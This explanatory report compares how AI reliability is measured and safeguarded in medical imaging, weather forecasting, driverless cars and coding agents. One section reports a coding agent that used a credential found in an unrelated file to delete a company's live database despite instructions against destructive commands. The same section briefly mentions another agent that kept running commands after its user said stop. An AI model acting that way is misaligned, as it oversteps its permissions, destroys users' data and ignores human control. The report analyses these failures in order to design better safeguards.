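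*From Adults to Children* (2026) tested models for adult chest X-rays on children's X-rays, and every model did worse. The strongest foundation models held up best when the researchers adapted them only lightly, but after full retraining, an older type of network did about as well as several of them. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) compared models for tissue images and found a weak to moderate link between size and robustness (correlations of 0.15 to 0.55). Some mid-sized models were among the most robust, and models with a billion or more parameters did no better.

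In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026), standard retraining did not make a foundation model robust to new kinds of scan. A method designed for such shifts did better on every dataset, but the researchers who tested it had also developed it. All three studies cover only medicine, so they are a narrower test than the one by Wiles and colleagues.

### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

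If better models were enough to make AI systems reliable across applications, reliability should rise with accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested this by measuring their four aspects of reliability with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Aspect | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Types of action | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
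| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether cost and time stay similar |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of normal accuracy that remains when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | Share that remains when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Wording | Share that remains when someone rephrases the task |
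| Predictability | Calibration | Whether confidence matches accuracy |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures (AUROC) |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close confidence is to the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0 |
| Limited severity | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Limited severity | Harm | How mild the violations were when they occurred |

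The overall score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Severity stays separate, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, date from early 2024, and the newest, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, from 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues also tested the agents with reworded instructions, changed data formats and tools that sometimes failed.

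Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has the latest results. Averaged over both benchmarks, Claude 3 Haiku succeeded on 16.7% of tasks and has a reliability score of 0.69, while GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.1% and scores 0.84. The highest reliability score of any agent is 0.87. Reliability lags behind accuracy most clearly on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Three agents in Princeton's *Benchmark* table for GAIA have the same reliability score, 0.82, despite accuracies of 26%, 55% and 76%.

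Reliability still lags behind accuracy, but the lag looks smaller when both are measured by their distance from a perfect score. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, the failure rate fell by about two thirds, while the distance from a perfect reliability score fell by about half. More accurate agents are also usually more reliable, with a correlation of about 0.92 between the two scores across the 15 agents.

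The outcome metric also counts steady failure as consistency. If a share p of the runs succeed, a task scores (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures. Four out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku therefore has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as the most accurate agent, because it nearly always fails. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that was independent of accuracy, and this one is, but it gives weak agents high scores that better agents can hardly improve on. (An earlier formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Four people outside the team noticed the mistake, so shared methods do get some of the promised scrutiny.)

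In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that separate measures of reliability would stop mattering if accuracy became high enough. For autonomous work with high stakes, they put that point at 99.9% to 99.999%, far above the accuracy of any of these agents. They think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the last, so they don't expect perfect reliability in three years, which is what they calculated by extending a straight line through their first results.

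### Why discrimination did not follow calibration

Rabanser and colleagues measured confidence by asking each agent, after a task, how sure it was that it had succeeded. Newer models are noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates successes from failures, improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated and in some recent models got worse. On GAIA, the most accurate agent has a better calibration score than Claude 3 Haiku (0.79 versus 0.38) but worse discrimination (an AUROC of 0.57 versus 0.73).

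Lowering all the confidence figures is enough to correct an agent's overconfidence, but it doesn't help users find the failed tasks. To tell failed tasks from successful ones, the agent has to recognise what went wrong in a particular case. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is harder on GAIA, where problems can come from anywhere on the web. In customer service there are fewer possible actions, and the simulated customer's reactions may help the agent notice a mistake.

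Despite the improving trend, confidence was still no better than chance at picking out failures for most agents on τ-bench. Even a single model can perform very differently on the two benchmarks. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page gives an AUROC of 0.57 on τ-bench, while the site's averages imply 0.80 on GAIA. A team that tested its confidence scores on web research would therefore trust them too much in customer service. GPT-5.2 handled tool faults better on τ-bench, keeping all of its accuracy there but only 62% of it on GAIA.

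Two benchmarks can prove that reliability on one task need not carry over to another, because one counterexample is enough, but they can't show how much reliability varies across all the jobs people give to agents. Rabanser and colleagues also used only 26 τ-bench tasks. If an agent usually gets the same result each time it repeats a task, a measured accuracy of 80% on that many tasks could easily be off by 15 points. They used only one agent program per benchmark, and a different program might change the results. Before the latest tests, they had to close several leaks that let agents find GAIA's answers in a stored file or on websites that had copied them.

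### Techniques, settings and procedures

Much of the disagreement about general techniques comes from not distinguishing between a technique, its settings and the procedure for choosing both. A technique may carry over to a new application even if its settings have to change, and the procedure may still be useful when the application needs a different technique with different settings.

Techniques usually still run when applied to a new task, and they often still help. Pretraining and augmentation are the best examples from image recognition. But the ranking of techniques changes with the task. In Wang and Zhang's comparison of 24 confidence methods, a different method discriminated best on each of the four question sets.

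Settings carry over badly, because they depend on the harm from errors and the cost of review as well as on the model. Suppose a reviewer can fix any error and the confidence scores are well calibrated. If the harm from a false diagnosis is 50 times the cost of a review, the system should send every answer with less than 98% confidence to a reviewer. If the harm from a wrong film genre is only twice the cost of a review, the threshold should be 50%. A vendor that used one threshold for both applications would create needless reviews of film genres or let through dangerous diagnostic errors.

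The procedure is to collect cases from the application, try several candidates on them, and keep what works. Results from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest how much such cases help. In one part of their study, they chose each method's settings using pictures from the new source, which developers often don't have. This raised the average accuracy of ordinary training from 67.0% to 68.9%. Switching to the best special method without those pictures raised it only to 67.2%. Most of the gain from using the pictures came from two of the seven datasets, including the wildlife camera dataset, where accuracy rose from 47.2% to 52.7%.

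Even a procedure for choosing settings rests on assumptions about the new application. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried choosing settings by leaving out one known source at a time to simulate an unknown one. Ordinary training then averaged only 63.8% accuracy, mainly because of one artificial dataset in which the link between colour and label changed from source to source. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new training method also specify how to choose its settings.

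Rabanser and colleagues likewise treat their metrics as a starting point and advise organisations to build tests around their own context and data. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful coding assistant, because a programmer checks its work, but would be unacceptable if it worked unattended. On some metrics, a high score can even accompany worse performance for the intended use. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score highly for consistency but be of little use.

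### European and American rules

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes the same general duties on all high-risk AI systems, from software that screens job applicants to some medical devices. It ties those duties to each system's "intended purpose", the use its provider has in mind, including the context and conditions.

- Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must consider its intended purpose and any misuse they can reasonably foresee, and test it against metrics and thresholds that suit that purpose and that they set in advance.
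- Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The oversight must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Overseers must be able to override the system, and the article specifically mentions automation bias.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. It lists redundancy, such as backup systems, as one way to achieve robustness.

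None of the three articles sets an error rate, but Article 14 prescribes a specific safeguard for one application, remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

Under the Act as passed, these duties start in August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, so providers need to check which date applies to their system.

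The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in the United States in January 2023, is voluntary and applies to every sector. Organisations that follow it should describe a system's intended purpose, users and setting, then measure and manage the risks they find there. They should also show that the system is valid and reliable, and document how far the evidence extends beyond the conditions in which they developed the system. Raji and colleagues had criticised NIST's earlier work for defining trustworthiness mainly by people's willingness to use a system. The 2023 framework instead treats validity and reliability as the foundation of trustworthiness. It sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a hospital and an online shop can both follow it and tolerate very different error rates.

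## What combinations do different applications use, and how well do they work?

Breast screening, weather forecasting, automated driving and software development each rely on a different main safeguard. In screening, radiologists still make every decision, and an AI score can determine how many of them read each image. Weather services use ensembles. Driverless cars depend on varied sensors and a safe way to stop. Programmers depend on tests and the ability to undo what an AI agent has done. The measured results are good in the first three fields, but coding agents have no comparable record. In April 2026, one deleted a company's live database.

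### Breast screening: one reader or two

A screening programme can raise a false alarm or miss a cancer. A false alarm leads to more scans, worry and sometimes a biopsy, but doctors usually settle the question within weeks. A missed cancer may stay hidden for a year or more, and doctors call it an interval cancer if it is found before the next screening. Screening finds cancer in only about six women in 1,000, so radiologists look at normal images nearly all day, and people tend to miss things in such work. The traditional safeguard is to have two radiologists read every image independently.

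The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could be used to select which examinations need a second radiologist. The system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. A radiologist still read every examination, so a wrongly low score could at most remove the second reading.

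Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work.

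| Outcome | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly checked that less reading did not lead to many more missed cancers. The researchers decided in advance to accept an interval-cancer rate up to 20% higher than with double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI arrangement narrowly passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as a proven reduction, but the trial did not show this, since a difference of that size could easily be chance.

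The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit to patients. The two groups had 53,043 and 52,872 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. At the rates in the table, screening with AI found about 75 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the remaining 64 would probably otherwise have been found at the next screening or later. Some may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping anyone. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of benefit. There were also fewer large or invasive interval cancers with AI, but the trial was not designed to test those differences.

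MASAI can't show how much of the gain came from the score and how much from the help in finding suspicious areas, because radiologists in the AI group had both. It also can't show whether fewer women will die. And a newer version of a model may not improve the part that matters. The comparison of model versions used past screening images and found that a newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the share stayed at about 45%. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of the women who later had an interval cancer would have had only one reader. (A second reader would not have helped if the tumour was invisible at the time.)

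### Breast screening: an alert after the first judgement

The German PRAIM study, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, where two radiologists read every examination. The software tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as normal. It also identified the most suspicious 1.5%, but did not alert the radiologist to them at first.

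For those suspicious examinations, the software works as a safety net:

1. The radiologist reads the images without any marks from the AI.
2. If the radiologist finds them suspicious, nothing further happens, because the woman's case already goes to a group of radiologists for a joint decision.
3. If the radiologist finds them unsuspicious, an alert opens and marks the area that led to the high score.
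4. The radiologist looks again and either changes the judgement or rejects the alert.

This order keeps radiologists from anchoring on the AI's marks, and it keeps alerts rare. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in eleven ended in a diagnosis, compared with about one in 160 for screened women in general, so radiologists had good reason to take the alerts seriously. The other radiologist might have noticed some of the 204 cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues' claim that they would otherwise have been missed is probably too strong.

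The normal tag is riskier, because a radiologist can see it before looking at the images. The median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged examinations and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. Radiologists using the AI software found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with the tag. Radiologists in the control group found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the AI had classed as normal, a rate almost twice as high. Perhaps the tag led radiologists to overlook some tumours, but the numbers of cancers are small and the two groups differed in other ways.

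After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same. The adjustment matters a good deal, because the rates without it were 6.4 and 6.0. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and some used it to read the images it had tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the harder ones. This left more cancers in the control group, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis to adjust for it.

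Most of the extra detections, about 0.6 per 1,000 women, were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. The increase in invasive cancers was small and could be due to chance. PRAIM had no data on interval cancers when Eisemann and colleagues published it, and some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software. But it covers far more radiologists and types of equipment than the randomised trial, and the two studies support each other, since screening with AI found more cancers in both without a large rise in false alarms.

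### Weather forecasting

A wrong weather forecast can be a minor inconvenience or leave a town unprepared for a flood, and the error shows within hours or days. Forecasters have used ensembles since the early 1990s. These work much better than a panel of language models voting on a question, because the members start from different estimates of the current weather, and errors in that estimate cause much of the forecast error.

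The atmosphere is chaotic, so two nearly identical starting states can lead to quite different weather a week later. Nobody knows the starting state exactly, because satellites, balloons and ground stations leave gaps and their instruments have errors. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) therefore runs its physics-based model once from its best estimate of the current state and 50 more times from slightly perturbed versions of it. The perturbations change quantities such as temperature and wind by about as much as measurement errors could explain. The model also includes some random variation, because its equations are approximate.

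If it rains in 30 of a weather model's 50 perturbed runs, the forecast is a 60% chance of rain. A farmer can decide to harvest early at a 30% chance, while a cyclist may ignore anything under 70%. The spread of the runs also shows whether the weather is predictable, which it is when they stay close together for ten days but not when they scatter after three.

Daily verification keeps these probabilities well calibrated, because every day brings thousands of new observations to check them against. For quantities such as temperature, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score, which for k members x₁ to xₖ and an observed value y is

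(1/k) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2k²) Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The first part of the score is the average distance between the members and the observed value. The second part subtracts half the average distance between members, counting each member's zero distance from itself, so disagreement between members lowers the score. Lower scores are better. Suppose three members predict 18, 20 and 22 degrees and the actual temperature is 21. The score is 1.67 − 0.89, or 0.78. If all three had predicted 20, the score would be 1, and with predictions of 10, 20 and 30 it would be 2.56. An ensemble therefore scores worse if its spread is too narrow or too wide.

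AI models now produce ensembles of this kind faster than physics-based models do. Google DeepMind's GenCast learned from about 40 years of past weather. It starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead, then repeats this until it reaches 15 days. Each ensemble member starts from different noise. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024), Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues compared GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast time. GenCast did better on 97.2% of them. One forecast took about eight minutes on a single specialised chip, whereas the physics-based ensemble takes hours on a supercomputer.

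ECMWF began running its own AI ensemble every day in July 2025, and reported that it beat the physics-based ensemble by up to 20% on some measures. ECMWF trained the AI model directly on a version of the score above. In November 2025, Google DeepMind introduced WeatherNext 2 and said it did better than the company's previous model on 99.9% of variables and forecast times.

These are averages over ordinary weather, but the warnings that save lives concern rare events. Training data from past decades contain few record heatwaves, and every member of an AI model's ensemble shares that gap. The AI models also take their starting states from the same observations and physics-based systems as the older forecasts, so a serious fault in those inputs would cause errors in both. ECMWF still runs its physics-based ensemble alongside the AI one, which gives forecasters a second method with partly different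 weaknesses.

### Automated driving: safeguards without a driver

A driving error can kill someone within a second or two. The most automated cars in commercial use are at Level 4, which means they drive without a human driver, but only under set conditions, such as on certain streets and in certain weather. This restriction itself reduces risk, because it keeps the cars away from situations their makers haven't prepared them for.

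Most driverless taxis combine three kinds of sensor. Cameras can read signs and traffic lights but do poorly in glare and darkness. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so it works at night, though heavy rain and fog weaken it. Radar gives a coarser picture, but it measures speed directly and works well in bad weather. Because the sensors do poorly in different conditions, they are a better combination than three cameras. They offer less protection against errors of interpretation. More sensors don't help, for example, if all three detect an object but the software wrongly predicts that it will stay still.

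Separate checks cover some of that risk. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, describes backup computers, brakes and steering in its safety reports, along with an independent collision-avoidance system that monitors the road directly ahead of and behind the car and can slow or stop it. Such a system has a much simpler job than the main software because it only has to detect an imminent collision, without identifying the object or taking the car's destination into account.

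When something fails, or the car leaves the conditions it was built for, the usual fallback is to stop in a safe place, but what is safe depends on the situation. In October 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over, dragging her along. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, but here it probably made her injuries worse. Cruise soon ended its driverless operations.

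Remote assistants help with problems that can wait. If roadworks block a lane, the car can stop or slow down and send pictures to an assistant, who identifies an open route around them. The car keeps control of its steering and brakes. An assistant can't prevent an imminent crash, because there isn't time. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 13 metres a second. If the assistant needs three seconds to understand the scene and react, and the connection adds 0.3 seconds, the car travels 44 metres before it starts to brake. A car that detects the danger itself could stop in less than half that distance.

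Even a person in the driving seat is a weak last safeguard when errors are rare. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

### Automated driving: the crash record

Waymo publishes how far its cars drive without a human driver, so researchers can calculate crash rates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study, covered 56.7 million miles. As summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the study found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle crashes that caused an injury were also significantly rarer.

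Waymo researchers made that comparison, so an independent check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides one. It is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. The main difficulty was that companies must report even the slightest contact involving a driverless car, while human drivers often report nothing. The three researchers therefore read every incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 22% of the 736 incidents met that standard, even when doubtful cases were included.

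Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo cars were in 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The rate of crashes with an injury was 81% lower. In Waymo's own figures, which run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles, that reduction is 82%. It is reassuring that the two results are so close, because Waymo's researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes and Teoh and colleagues do not.

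The comparison of cities is less consistent between studies. In the independent study, Waymo's advantage was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Waymo's figures for injuries, it is 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco. Part of the reason is that Arizona's threshold for a police-reported crash was $300 of damage, against $1,000 in California, which makes human drivers in Phoenix look worse in a count of all reported crashes. Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark for the streets its taxis use most.

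Several other limits apply:

- The figures compare whole vehicles, so they can't show whether the sensors, the separate checks or the restricted driving area did most of the work.
- About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, which reduces injuries without any better driving.
- Both sets of figures exclude motorways. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so the two may still have driven on rather different roads.
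- The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.
- Other companies don't publish comparable mileage, so the results apply only to Waymo.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles. At the human rate in the study's data, human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1, with about a one in three chance of having none. Much longer distances without a fatal crash are needed to give strong evidence of a rate below the human one.

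The types of crash that remain also suggest some limits of the car's own safeguards. In Waymo's injury figures, crashes between vehicles at intersections fell from an expected 404 to 15. Rear-end crashes fell much less, from an expected 169 to 88, and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Judging from the independent study, the Waymo car is usually the one in front, so it can brake more smoothly but can't make the driver behind stop in time.

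### Coding agents: tests, permissions and backups

Most errors by coding agents do little harm. A bug found before release harms nobody, and programmers keep old versions of their code, so they can go back to one that worked. An agent that can also run commands on live systems can do far more damage, and some of its errors stay hidden for months.

Developers commonly use four safeguards. Automated tests run the new code on known cases and reject it if the results are wrong. They are quick and consistent, but they catch only the errors someone thought to test for. Restricted permissions limit what the agent can reach. For example, it might work on a copy of the system, called a staging environment, without the password to the real one. Approval prompts make the agent wait for a person before risky actions, though people who see too many prompts stop reading them. Backups let the owner restore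 data if the other safeguards fail.

The tests apply to code, and the other three apply to actions. A company with excellent tests can still lose its data, because a command to delete a database may be valid code.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in about nine seconds. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

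The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when a login failed. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the holder to delete volumes. The volume the agent deleted held the live data.

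On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter but no record of their bookings. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup and rebuilt what it could from payment records, calendars and emails. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

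Railway gave its side in a post by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together, the accounts allow a fairly complete list of the safeguards:

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Written instructions against destructive commands | Present, but the agent did not follow them |
| Separate staging environment | The token also worked on live data |
| Restricted permissions | The token gave access to the whole account |
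| Approval by a person | Railway's programming interface did not ask for any |
| Delay before deletion | 48 hours on Railway's website, none in the programming interface |
| Backups of the volume | Became unavailable together with the volume |
| Railway's separate disaster backups | Survived, and made the recovery possible |

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's access could be limited. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to do this. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, but the website did not make clear which one to choose, and the easiest path produced one with too much access. If Abdelwahab is right, PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by choosing a narrower token, though Railway made it easy to choose the wrong one.

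The token's excessive access is an example of a common cause, because it defeated both the staging environment and the permissions. The programming interface had no confirmation prompt or delay, so a valid request was enough to delete the data. Railway's ordinary backups disappeared from view along with the data they were meant to protect, and only the disaster backups were separate enough to survive.

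Crane emphasizes a text in which the model, when he asked for an explanation, listed the rules it had broken. The text is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what caused the mistake. The more useful lesson is that a written instruction can't enforce anything. A token without permission to delete would have stopped the command whatever the model produced.

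Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and now also delays the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab writes that the problem can't happen again. That seems right if someone notices the deletion within two days (Crane noticed at once), but the delay won't help if an agent quietly overwrites one customer's bookings and nobody notices for a month. Crane wants a person to confirm destructive commands through a separate channel, such as a text message. The separate channel matters because an agent could type "DELETE" into an ordinary confirmation box itself.

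Crane lists several other incidents involving Cursor, including one in which an agent kept running commands after its user had told it to stop. Without the number of tasks that went well, though, these incidents don't show how often such failures happen.

### Why the combinations differ

| | Breast screening | Weather forecasting | Automated driving | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What an error costs | Late diagnosis or needless tests | From a spoiled picnic to an unexpected flood | Injury or death | From a small bug to lost data |
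| How soon it shows | Weeks for a false alarm, up to two years for a missed cancer | Hours to about two weeks | Immediately | Seconds to months |
| Mitigations used | AI risk score, one or two readers, alerts | Ensembles, daily verification | Restricted area, varied sensors, separate checks, safe stop, remote assistance | Tests, permissions, approval prompts, backups |
| What does most of the work | Radiologists, with AI directing their attention | The ensemble, with corrections from verification | The car's own systems | Tests for code, permissions and backups for actions |
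| Measured result | 29% more cancers found with 44% less reading (MASAI) | Better than the physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of measures (GenCast) | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes (Waymo) | No reliable incident rate |

The role people play depends mostly on how much time passes between an output and the harm it could cause. A mammogram can wait a day for a second radiologist, so human review fits easily. A car at an intersection can't wait even three seconds, because a delay could be fatal, so its makers put the safeguards on board and leave remote staff the questions that aren't urgent. Coding agents fall between the two. An agent doesn't have to delete a volume within nine seconds, so a delay would do almost no harm.

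Whether an error can be reversed matters nearly as much. Programmers can tolerate many errors in code because they can go back to an earlier version, and backups or delayed deletion protect data in the same way. A collision can't be undone. A cancer found two years late is somewhere in between, since treatment may still work but can't make up for the delay.

The speed and amount of feedback determine how well an organisation can tune its safeguards. Weather services can check every forecast within days, so they can correct small errors in their probabilities. Screening programmes wait up to two years to learn what they missed. Some of the safety-net alerts that German radiologists rejected may have been for real cancers, but Eisemann and colleagues could not yet tell how many. Developers of driverless cars get plenty of feedback on small errors but very little on fatal ones.

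Whether an ensemble is worth using depends on where the errors come from. Much of the uncertainty in a weather forecast comes from the starting state, which forecasters can vary many times. Varying a mammogram, however, can't reveal a tumour that the image doesn't show.

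## How is a combination chosen for one application?

Teams that start from a list of techniques easily end up with the ones they already know. It is safer to start from the harm that errors could do and work back to the techniques, in roughly this order:

1. State the task, the conditions of use and the error rate that users can tolerate.
2. List the harmful errors and trace how each could reach someone.
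3. Measure which errors occur together.
4. Match mitigations to the causes of those errors.
5. Set thresholds by what each kind of mistake costs.
6. Decide what happens when a mitigation itself fails.

The first step alone can rule out a design. Suppose a doctors' practice files 200 AI summaries a day and will accept one false diagnosis a month in its records. Over 20 working days, that is one in 4,000 summaries, or 0.025%. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, 6.08% were still wrong after reviewers checked the 2,000 least confident answers. Even if only one error in ten were a false diagnosis, the rate would be 24 times too high, and no adjustment of the threshold would lower it enough. The practice would have to change the task, for instance by letting the software route letters but not write diagnoses. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe a similar rule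 for medical trials of AI. The office is less willing to allow a trial the more harm a wrong answer could do and the harder that harm is to undo.

### From a harm to a requirement

Engineers have several methods of hazard analysis for the second step. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson, co-author of the experiment with 27 versions of one program, developed at MIT. It treats accidents as failures of control, so it can find dangers in a system whose parts all work as designed. Applied to the false diabetes diagnosis in London, it would go like this:

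1. The analysts name a loss and the hazard that leads to it. Here the loss is a patient who gets the wrong care, and the hazard is a record with a diagnosis that no source document supports.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what. The software drafts a summary, the reviewer decides whether to file it, and the filed record can trigger a screening invitation.
3. They take each action and ask how it could be unsafe. Someone might omit it, do it when they shouldn't, do it at the wrong moment, or stop too early or too late. A reviewer might, for example, file a summary before finishing the correction.
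4. They ask how that could come about. The reviewer might get distracted halfway through, while the screen still offers the original version.

The resulting requirement is that once a reviewer has started to correct a summary, the software must not file the original unless the reviewer deliberately discards the correction. Developers can build and test this, but they can't test an instruction to be careful. However, STPA gives no error rates and covers only the scenarios that the analysts think of.

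### Matching mitigations to causes

In the third step, the team tests every candidate model, automatic check and reviewer on the same cases with known answers. It records the results in a table with one row per case and one column per candidate. The rows where every candidate failed deserve the closest reading, because no combination of these candidates would have gotten those cases right.

A random sample may contain far too few errors to compare second checks. At an error rate of 10%, 300 cases give about 30 errors, and a first check that misses 10% of those leaves about three. The team can add known errors from complaints and past corrections, as long as it doesn't then use the enlarged set to estimate how common errors are.

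Reading the failures usually suggests their causes, and the cause determines which mitigations have a chance:

| Cause | May help | Probably won't help |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a document it needs | Looking the document up | A vote among models that lack it too |
| The scan or photo is unreadable | Asking for a better one | A second reader of the same image |
| The request is ambiguous | Asking the user what they meant | A confidence threshold |
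| The model has learned something false | A fixed rule or an outside source | More runs of the same model |
| An agent has access it doesn't need | Narrower permissions | A written instruction |

Unreadable inputs are among the easier problems to handle, because a program can often detect them before the model answers. *Planning for Mistakes* suggests testing camera images for darkness, low contrast and blur, and relying on a backup when an image fails the test.

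The team also has to decide how outputs reach people. The same chapter describes three options from Geoff Hulten. A system can act by itself, prompt the user to approve an action, or organise and annotate information that the user acts on. Acting alone suits outputs that are nearly always right or do little damage when wrong. Prompts suit uncertain or high-stakes decisions, as long as the prompts are rare. Annotation can work even when mistakes are common, because the user makes the decision. A design can also combine these options. The driverless train in the chapter handles most situations itself but requests help from a remote operator if an obstacle hasn't moved within twenty seconds.

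### What a review is worth

The 10,000-case example shows how the cost of an error changes the design. Reviewing the 2,000 least confident answers removes a net 392 errors. Suppose each review costs $5. The table compares this design with reviewing everything, first assuming that reviewers still catch 70% of errors, then that the extra load lowers this to 50%. All figures are illustrative.

| Design | Cost of review | Net errors removed | Gain if an error costs $20 | Gain if an error costs $5,000 |
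|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 2,000 cases | $10,000 | 392 | −$2,160 | $1,950,000 |
| Review all 10,000, catch rate 70% | $50,000 | 520 | −$39,600 | $2,550,000 |
| Review all 10,000, catch rate 50% | $50,000 | 320 | −$43,600 | $1,550,000 |

Selective review costs more than the harm it prevents when each error costs $20. If each error costs $5,000, spending $10,000 on review prevents $1.96 million of harm. The break-even point is about $25.50 per error.

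Reviewing everything adds 8,000 reviews, which cost $40,000 and remove another 128 errors, or about $312 per error. That is worth paying if an error costs $5,000, but only while the reviewers stay alert. If their catch rate falls below about 57%, full review costs five times as much as selective review and removes fewer errors, so it isn't justified however much an error costs.

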